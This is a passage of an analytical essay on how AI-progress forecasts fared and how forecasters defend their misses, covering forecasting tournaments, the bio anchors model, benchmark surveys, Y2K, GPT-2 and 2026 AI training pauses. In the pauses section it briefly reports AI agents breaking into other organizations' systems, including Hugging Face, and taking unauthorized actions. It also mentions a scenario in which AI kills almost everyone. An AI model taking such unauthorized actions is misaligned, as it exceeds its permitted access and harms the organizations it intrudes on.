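The best-documented misses of this kind come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams over four months and could win prizes for both accuracy and persuasive written reasons (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

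Three of the questions were about how well AI would score on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

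| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts also did badly, but they gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes are far from independent, because better language models raised all the scores. The real figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

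The same forecasters overestimated green technology, so a general tendency to underestimate new technology doesn't explain their errors on the AI questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the real price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

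The unpredictability defense isn't very convincing either, because the participants had been warned. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH and MMLU, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they greatly underestimated both. They expected about 13 percent on MATH by mid-2022, and the best model got 50. That result came out while the institute's tournament was under way. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's next contest, for 2023.

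Some of the tournament's teams pointed out that AI had been advancing faster than predicted. According to Hadshar, others answered that this gave too much weight to the recent past. They also argued that scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more data and computing power, might stop holding, so progress would need new breakthroughs. This worry was reasonable in 2022, and when the scores kept rising, the superforecasters who held it had a specific assumption to reconsider.

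The organizers reported that respondents, "especially superforecasters", had underestimated AI progress. But they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far and beliefs about long-run risks, and concluded that the results are little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. That conclusion is fair to both sides, but most of the 38 questions were not about AI benchmarks. A forecaster who was right about hydrogen and wrong about MATH could get the same overall score as one with the opposite results. A correlation based on that score can't show whether the people who foresaw the AI results also had better judgment about AI in the long run.

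### Whether the long-range forecasts moved

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other side's mind during the tournament's four months of discussion. At the end, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, was 2060. The AI experts' median was 2046, though only nine of them answered.

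The long-range answers also depended heavily on the wording. In a survey just after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070. About 26 percent of them gave it at least a 50 percent chance by then, but 38 percent agreed with the statement that AGI would arrive within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was running monthly surveys with a different panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters again answered a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. About three quarters stayed within a point of their old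 answer.

The median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. This implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), with the chance reaching 50 percent only after that year. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047, which implies a 40 percent chance by 2047. That is far above the 13 percent by 2070 from the earlier survey, but the people and the definition of AGI had both changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one superforecaster learned.

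Their short-range forecasts were still too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent shortly after the survey closed. A comment on the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so the new model solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, though together they had solved three. The comment is right that the jump looks bigger than it was, but the experts knew what the test was when they made their forecasts.

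In April and May 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon measured by METR to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older estimate of the trend. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had adopted by then, the time horizon would pass six hours by December. The experts' forecast matches what the older trend would predict without the recent acceleration, though they may not have reasoned this way.

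### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this period when she was a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. To predict when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, she estimated in a 2020 report when someone would first be able to afford the computation to train it.

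To estimate how much computation this would take, she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and the most extreme from all the calculations in all the brains in the history of evolution, about 10⁴⁵. She gave each anchor a weight. Then she estimated how fast the available computation would grow as companies spent more, chips got cheaper, and better algorithms got more out of each calculation. If effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of g every year, the wait is

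years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(g)

The result was a median of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. When the institute put some of the superforecasters' forecasts into her model, the median came out at about 2080.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem, concludes that the method held up well but the inputs were wrong. It uses figures that John Crox compiled from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She put algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year, when it was actually about 3-fold. The rest of the error came from the amount of computation, which her inputs had growing about 2.8-fold a year. It grew 3.6-fold, partly because companies trained their models for longer.

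The formula shows how much each error matters. The table uses a trillionfold gap, roughly what the model had to cover, and constant growth, which the full model did not assume.

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 22 |
| Amount of computation corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

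Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes most of the ten-year difference.

Most of that error came from Cotra's evidence. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, or improved about 1.7-fold a year. The image test was hard by 2012 standards but had become easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the frontier. The rest of the error, a little under a third on a logarithmic scale, came from her decision to assume slower progress than in the study, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability that nobody can measure yet.

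A forecaster who says that AI surprised everyone can keep every number in her model, and nobody learns what to change. If she instead blames the miss on algorithmic progress, she has to give up the 1.3 figure for it, and anyone who keeps the rest of the model then has to accept an earlier date. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. In Lakatos's terms, the repair is at least theoretically progressive, because it gives a new date that can turn out to be wrong.

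Cotra had also stated the reservation in advance, writing in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model and that many readers would want to change her assumptions about it. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this passage at the time as a reason for doubt.

The post-mortem has two problems. AGI has not arrived, so the corrected date of 2030 has only been compared with what other forecasters now expect, and they could all be too early. (Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote AI 2027.) The original forecast of about 2050 also isn't a miss yet, because AGI has not arrived. Only its assumptions about 2020 to 2025 have clearly failed.

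A wrong input also does not excuse overconfidence. Cotra's model put the chance of a date as early as today's median below 10 percent. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had objected that the model treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values. If Cotra had used ranges, the model would have put more probability on early dates, and the same surprise would have counted less against it.

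### Caplan's exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labor economics course, and it got a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. Caplan had never lost a public bet. Two months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A.

Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the exam answers, because he had posted them on his blog. Unlike most defenses, this one could be tested within weeks, since a model that had memorized the answers should do much worse on a new exam. GPT-4 took a new exam and got another A. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades," Caplan wrote. "GPT-4 is the wolf." He accepted that he would probably lose the bet, which had almost six years left to run.

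The terms of the bet made the result hard for Caplan to dismiss. He had chosen the exams and graded them himself, so he could not credibly say that an A meant nothing. He could have said that he had never doubted AI would pass exams and had doubted only its usefulness, but he had bet money on the exams.

### What a benchmark measures

Many skeptics say that the test was the wrong one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in January 2022 that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when you push the table. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots were answering the question correctly. A single case can refute a prediction that something will never happen, but no amount of waiting can prove it, which is the reverse of a prediction that something will still happen.

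LeCun's defenders can say that producing the right sentence about a table is different from understanding tables, and that his example had become famous enough for models to pick up the answer. LeCun still holds the general view. In November 2026 he replied to Musk that no car can yet learn to drive as a teenager does, making the same distinction between what AI has been trained to do and what it can learn.

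François Chollet, whose 2021 forecast Musk called too conservative, had given the best argument for this distinction in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. A developer with enough data can train a program to do well on almost any fixed test, so a high score shows skill at that test but may not show any ability to learn other skills. Chollet also published ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to be hard to prepare for, so he had said in advance what kind of result would impress him.

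He later revised his forecast in response to such results. In September 2025 Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* described him as "a bit of an AI bear" who now said his timelines had shortened because researchers had made progress on the obstacles he thought most important. Dwarkesh Patel had lengthened his timelines because he saw no easy way to give models the human ability to learn on the job, and neither man was relying mainly on benchmark scores.

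The objection that benchmarks don't measure intelligence can be sound, but it doesn't excuse a wrong forecast of a benchmark score. The institute had asked its superforecasters what AI would score on MATH, and a superforecaster who gave the actual score a 9 percent chance was wrong about the score, whatever MATH measures. She can use the objection only to argue that her date for AGI should stay the same, and then she ought to name a better test.

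In 2025, Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). The Forecasting Research Institute suggested in July 2026 that AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's evolving set of questions, and on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

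Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, had also been doubtful in 2025, though he didn't give a date. His reply is unusually direct. In de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he says that his earlier verdict on AI forecasters "was probably true at the time". He had thought language models might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Now that they can solve important open problems in mathematics, he writes, "that's clearly no longer the case." He names the premise and gives it up. (He also works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so the concession costs him less than it would cost some others.)

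Others dispute what the results measure. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions settled so far on the institute's benchmark tend to cover short periods and rely on data series, whereas its clients more often ask about new situations with little data. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is specific enough to check as the longer-term questions come due.

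Some independent evidence supports caution. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant, but four of them individually beat every AI. Whether AI has "matched top human forecasters" therefore depends on whether it has to match the best team or the best person, which neither Silver nor Cowen had to specify in conversation. In the spring of 2025, the professionals had led the AI team by about 20 points. Silver would be right only if that progress stalled for most of a decade, so his forecast looks much too slow by either standard.

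### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who expected fast progress also made such misses. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, began a survey of what would happen by the end of 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through X and the site's newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

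| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
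| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The starting scores for the first two tests and for FrontierMath include a model called o3, announced while the survey was open.)

The median forecast was close on two tests, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench. Epoch AI argues that forecasters as a group need not update much on the SWE-bench result. They had good reasons to expect a high score, because companies were working hard on that test in particular and scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. The seven-point shortfall might also just be chance.

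This is the bad-luck defense, made on the forecasters' behalf, and it is plausible for so small an error. Epoch AI doubted another excuse, that flawed questions had capped the score, because it estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the questions were flawed. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16 percent were, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so the forecasters may have been nearly right about the models' ability but wrong about how high a score the flawed test allowed.

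Bad luck explains much less of the error in the revenue forecasts. Epoch AI considers whether people misread the question or started from an outdated figure. But correcting the starting figure to $6.4 billion and tripling it, as the more optimistic extrapolators would have done, still gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue had grown almost fivefold in a year. Here the forecasters do need to revise how fast they expect customers' spending on AI to grow.

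Epoch AI points to two mistakes in the written reasons forecasters gave for their Cybench predictions. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting scores that made their models look dangerous. The second mistake is about companies' behavior and has little bearing on how fast AI improves.

The survey also found that people who expected human-level AI early were no better at predicting AI progress. Those who expected it after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 is about as likely to forecast FrontierMath scores correctly as someone who expects it in 2060, so a correct forecast gives neither of them much reason to change their date.

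Cotra took part and came third. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite mistake, underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI will be. She thought she had done this herself in earlier years, but she could not be sure because she had not written those predictions down.

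## Warnings said to have prevented what they predicted

A forecaster who warned of a disaster that never came can say that people listened and prevented it. The superforecasters of 2022 could not use this defense, because the events they had thought unlikely happened.

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a forecast can defeat itself, using one of Karl Marx's as his example. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, but socialists who believed him helped workers form unions, which slowed that trend. So one of the failed predictions that Lakatos cited against Marxism may have failed partly because Marxists acted on it. In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Merton called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy". The article is about the opposite case, in which a false belief makes itself true, as when a rumor that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to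 empty it. Neither happens in astronomy, since Halley's comet keeps to its orbit whatever anyone predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists later names for Merton's idea, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Herbert Simon, who made the chess forecast, showed this for election predictions in 1954. Let q be the probability she publishes and f(q) the real probability once people have heard it. Her forecast is accurate if f(q) = q. Suppose a disaster has an 80 percent chance if nobody expects it, and that people take more care the more likely they think it is:

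f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

If a forecaster announces an 80 percent chance, people do enough to bring the real chance down to 32 percent. If she announces 50 percent, they bring it down to exactly 50, so her forecast is accurate. Simon proved that at least one figure always remains accurate after it is announced, provided that a small change in the announcement never causes a sudden jump in the response.

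If a forecaster gave an 80 percent chance that a disaster would actually happen, and now says that her warning reduced that chance, she is admitting that her figure was too high. She could have avoided this by giving 80 percent as the chance of disaster if nobody acted.

### Telling a good warning from a false alarm

If the danger was real and the precautions worked, nothing happens. If there was never any danger, nothing happens either. Both views make a quiet outcome nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the quiet is no evidence for either. A claim of prevention needs support from elsewhere:

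- People acted because of the warning, and would not have done so anyway.
- They acted before the date.
- They did enough to make a difference of the size claimed.
- Places that did not act fared worse.

The comparison with other places is usually the most informative. Suppose a town ignored the warning and turned out fine. If the danger was real, the town had a 60 percent chance of serious trouble, and if it was not, a 5 percent chance of similar trouble from another cause. An onlooker who had given the danger a 50 percent chance of being real should lower that to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95), or about 30 percent. Ten such towns would be much stronger evidence, unless they all escaped for the same reason.

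### The year-2000 bug

Programmers once saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance that this would cause a worldwide recession at 70 percent. Companies and governments repaired or replaced their software, and the consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and the world economy grew by more than 4 percent that year. A US Senate committee included the words "Crisis Averted" in the title of its final report.

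Everyone agrees that the Y2K warnings led people to act in time and on a huge scale, but people disagree about what the places that did little show. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was wasted, and comparisons with those places give him a strong case. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared late or spent little, and they had few problems. The US State Department was worried enough to let nonessential staff and their families leave Russia and three neighboring countries before the new year, but the power stayed on. In the United States, an estimated 1.5 million small businesses made no repairs. On the first working day of 2000, the government agency that helps such businesses took about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. Many organizations had also begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, which should have revealed many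 of the faults early, but few appeared.

Defenders of the repairs answer that none of these places had really gone without them. Russia also depended less on computers. Italian firms ran much of the same software as American firms and received the same corrected versions. Late starters could buy methods that others had paid to develop. Banks, airlines and telephone companies had prepared in nearly every country because their foreign partners insisted on it. Martyn Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, has said that engineers found and fixed many serious faults. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some of the faults that were missed were serious too. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000 and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

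The bug was therefore real, and the repairs probably prevented some harm, but that doesn't show they prevented Yardeni's recession. A system that wasn't repaired in advance could usually be repaired once it failed. A shop whose till printed the wrong year could fix it the next morning, which is why small businesses had so little trouble. Later repair wasn't enough everywhere, because a hospital can't take back a wrong test result. The comparisons are good evidence about shops and schools but very weak evidence about banks, since hardly any bank took the risk of doing nothing.

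### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. OpenAI warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse, but gave no probabilities or dates.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it worked with outside researchers, who found that readers fairly often judged the model's articles credible and that extremists could adapt it for propaganda. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had called the staged release an experiment and did not claim to have prevented anything. Others have since cited the episode both as a good example of caution and as a publicity stunt.

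It would be wrong to claim that withholding the full-size GPT-2 model prevented a flood of fake news, because no flood followed its release. OpenAI had kept a model of that size from the public for only about six months when two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy in August 2019. From November, anyone could download the original. OpenAI also published a program that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output, but there is little sign that websites relied on it, which weakens the defense that the delay gave them time to prepare.

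The warning holds up better as a forecast about language models in general. By 2023 people were using much stronger models to write phishing emails and fill junk news sites. The warning came early, so the right defense is that it was off on timing.

### The 2024 elections

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. That January the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its report warned that AI would make convincing fakes easy to produce and that these could disrupt the elections. Within days somebody phoned thousands of New Hampshire voters with an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary.

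American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls in February. That month, 20 technology companies signed an agreement in Munich to detect and label deceptive election content. Several AI companies stopped their image generators from depicting candidates, and OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for such images in the month before the American election.

The measured effects were small. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 AI fakes that went viral during the British, French and European campaigns, and found no sign that any had changed a result. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections.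 They judged that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that the makers of the rest could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

Meta came closest to claiming that it had prevented the predicted harm, saying that the volume of AI fakes had stayed low and that its existing policies had been enough to reduce the risk. Other cases give this little support. Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia all voted before the companies signed the Munich agreement, and AI fakes did not visibly decide those elections either. From August, Musk's chatbot Grok let users make pictures of the American candidates with few restrictions. They made a great many, but these seem to have mostly amused people who had already chosen a side. OpenAI refused 250,000 requests for such pictures, which shows that people wanted them but doesn't show that they would have misled voters.

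This is somewhat uncertain because fact-checkers see little of what people share in private messages. The ban on AI voices may also have deterred others from copying the New Hampshire call. But the forecasters seem to have been wrong mainly about voters, who were harder to fool than expected, or already had plenty of lies to choose from that were easier to make.

### The pauses of 2026

Timeline forecasters will have a similar defense when their dates pass, because AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI paused again for 11 days in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.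 The company then halted the release of its next model, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

Anthropic paused some work after its models broke into other organizations' systems and had resumed most of it by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a delay to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. An earlier release was also late, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which cites a post by Amodei about the model Mythos.

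| Company | What it paused or withheld | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Some work after its cyber incidents | Several weeks, mostly over by 1 September |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
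| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September, no end date given |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Reported 30 November, no end date given |

Suppose a forecaster expected a superhuman coder in March 2027, one arrives in March 2028, and she blames the pauses for the delay. Withheld releases do little to support her explanation, because she forecast when a company would have such a coder, and a company can keep using a model it hasn't released.

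If a company stops all work for two weeks and then resumes at the same pace, everything will be two weeks late. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, two weeks is about a ninth of a doubling, so the company's best model would have a time horizon about 8 percent shorter than it would have had without the pause. A year-long pause would delay the company by three doublings, leaving the time horizon at an eighth of what it could have been.

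A company's pause may delay the world's first superhuman coder even less than it delays the company's own. If a rival is one week behind, a two-week pause by the leader delays the first superhuman coder by only one week. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Pauses at different companies also can't simply be added together, because the companies were working at the same time. Even if they could, the total would be 95 days: 25 for OpenAI's two training pauses, 42 for Anthropic's pretraining delay and perhaps 28 for its earlier pause. Nearly nine months of the slip would still need another explanation.

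Even these figures overstate the delay, because none of the pauses stopped all work. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments while its largest run was on hold. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research also continued at Anthropic and made up for part of the delay. But a company can slow down for longer than a pause lasts. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more employees. If that permanently cut its pace by a tenth, a milestone 12 months away would take a little over 13 months. The company would have to work at half its old pace for the milestone to take 24 months.

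A law could do more. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If a superhuman coder is four model generations away, four 90-day waits would total almost a year, though people would keep working during them. If AI doubles the pace of research, losing its help for 90 days would delay progress by 45 days, or half a year over four generations. The delay would be shorter if older models could still help.

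### Who caused the pauses

A forecaster would also have to show that her warning caused the pause. OpenAI said it took its August measures because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its model Astra could be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. These reasons were things that had already happened, not forecasts about 2027. A forecaster who blames a missed prediction on those pauses is therefore claiming an exogenous shock, and the calculation for shocks applies. Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which he called proactive. Warnings could more plausibly have influenced that delay, but his statement doesn't show whose warnings did.

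Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Its author still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Lifland and his coauthors did not want the *AI 2027* scenario, which has one ending in which AI kills almost everyone, to come true. Its website says they hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) goes further, arguing for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.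 On that view, pauses of two to six weeks are far too short, and it would be odd for him to credit them later with a delay of a year. The "technically feasible" condition on his newer forecasts would not justify that either.

The pauses might have done more to prevent other parts of the scenario. In the story, China steals a copy of OpenBrain's model in February 2027. Anthropic says it delayed pretraining largely to guard its models against theft, and six weeks of security work could be enough to stop one. If February passes without a theft, the authors could reasonably say that companies had taken such warnings seriously. To show that the precautions prevented a theft, the authors would need evidence of foiled attempts, or of thefts from companies that had done less.

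### When a false alarm is the right mistake

A forecaster whose warning neither came true nor prevented anything can still say that people were right to act on it. A precaution is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, L is the loss that the precaution would avoid if the disaster struck, and C is what the precaution costs.

Suppose an engineer tells a water company that a software fault has a 10 percent chance of stopping its pumps, which would cost $90 million. A $2 million repair would avoid $50 million of that loss. The expected saving is 10 percent of $50 million, or $5 million, so the company should pay for the repair, as it should at any probability above 4 percent. If the company later learns that the pumps would have kept running anyway, it has lost $2 million, but the decision was still good and the engineer can fairly use the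 right-mistake defense.

Now suppose she privately believes 10 percent but tells the board 70 to make sure it acts. The repair was worthwhile either way, but the board is also considering a $20 million backup plant that would avoid the remaining $40 million. At 70 percent the plant seems to be worth $28 million, so the board builds it. At 10 percent it is worth $4 million, so her exaggeration has cost the company $16 million on average. The stakes justified the repair, but they were not evidence that the fault was more likely. The formula already included them as L, so she counted them twice by raising p as well.

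The US Commerce Department put American spending on year-2000 repairs at about $100 billion. By the same calculation, if the chance of disaster without repairs was 10 percent, defenders would have to argue that the repairs avoided at least $1 trillion of losses, beyond what companies could have avoided by fixing systems as they failed. If the chance was 50 percent, $200 billion would have been enough.

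Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, note that two analysts can be equally skilled even if one dreads missing a disaster and the other dreads false alarms. But critics tend to punish whichever mistake was most recent. Tetlock and Mellers describe agencies that lower their threshold for warning after missing a disaster, become known for false alarms, and then raise it until they miss the next disaster. An engineer who said 70 percent when she believed 10 contributes to that cycle. If nothing happens that year, the board will discount her next figure. If she then gives an honest 10 percent, the board may not pay for a repair that is well worth making.

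## How often each defense appears among the AI forecasters

No one seems to have published a count of how often AI forecasters use each of these defenses. Several people have collected AI predictions to check whether they came true, but did not record what the forecasters said afterwards. Few of the bigger predictions have come due. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the field and lists a lack of resolved predictions among its main weaknesses.

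### What the existing collections record

The best-known collection of AI predictions dates from 2012, when two researchers working for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the literature and found 257 made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Only 15 of those predictions, most of them decades old, had passed their dates, so there was no miss to explain yet for the other 80.

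The spreadsheet does record how people arrived at their predictions, for example from a causal model or on an expert's authority. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken one of the columns recording this for a list of who was an expert. Their well-known finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions therefore rests on an error, and they agree that it does. Kurzweil and four others appear in both groups, because the collection includes several predictions by each.

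Armstrong also had to turn each statement into a single year. According to Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, he took the midpoint when someone gave a range. A person who said "between 2005 and 2030" would go down as 2017, and would seem to have missed with more than a decade of her range still to run. (Armstrong's own forecast from 2007, which put AI in 2207, is in the collection too. He wrote in the same post that he no longer stood by it, which makes him one of the few people to concede a forecast nearly two centuries early.)

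The research group AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and some other entries, and added a few predictions. The resulting *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions. Their median date by Armstrong's method is 2030, so at least half are not yet due.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why failed predictions are not typical of the rest. Suppose that in each of 1990, 2000 and 2010, ten people predict AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. By 2012, 30 of the 90 predictions have failed, of which 20 are ten-year predictions and 10 are twenty-year predictions. A researcher who interviewed the 30 people who had missed would hear mostly from those who favor short deadlines, who may well defend themselves differently from the others.

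Newer lists have more misses. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a web page apparently compiled by AI, lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people, including six by Musk. It grades the predictions but leaves out the forecasters' replies. It also counts a miss against Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, although he gave probabilities and the date it uses was only the early end of his range. A researcher can use a list like this to find cases but would have to check each one.

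### Rules for coding the cases

The table below covers 12 misses by nine forecasters, under these rules:

- Each forecaster has one row per miss. A team counts as one forecaster, and a list of predictions that the forecaster graded together counts as one miss.
- "Yes" requires the forecaster's own words about the miss. A defense that someone else made on her behalf does not count.
- A question mark means that only a paraphrase survives, that the statement may not be about this miss, or that it fits another category equally well.
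- A concession is an admission that the forecast, or a belief behind it, was wrong. A forecaster can concede and defend herself in the same row.
- "New date" means another date for the same event. "Changed probability" means that she now calls something more or less likely than before.
- A dash means only that no such statement has turned up.

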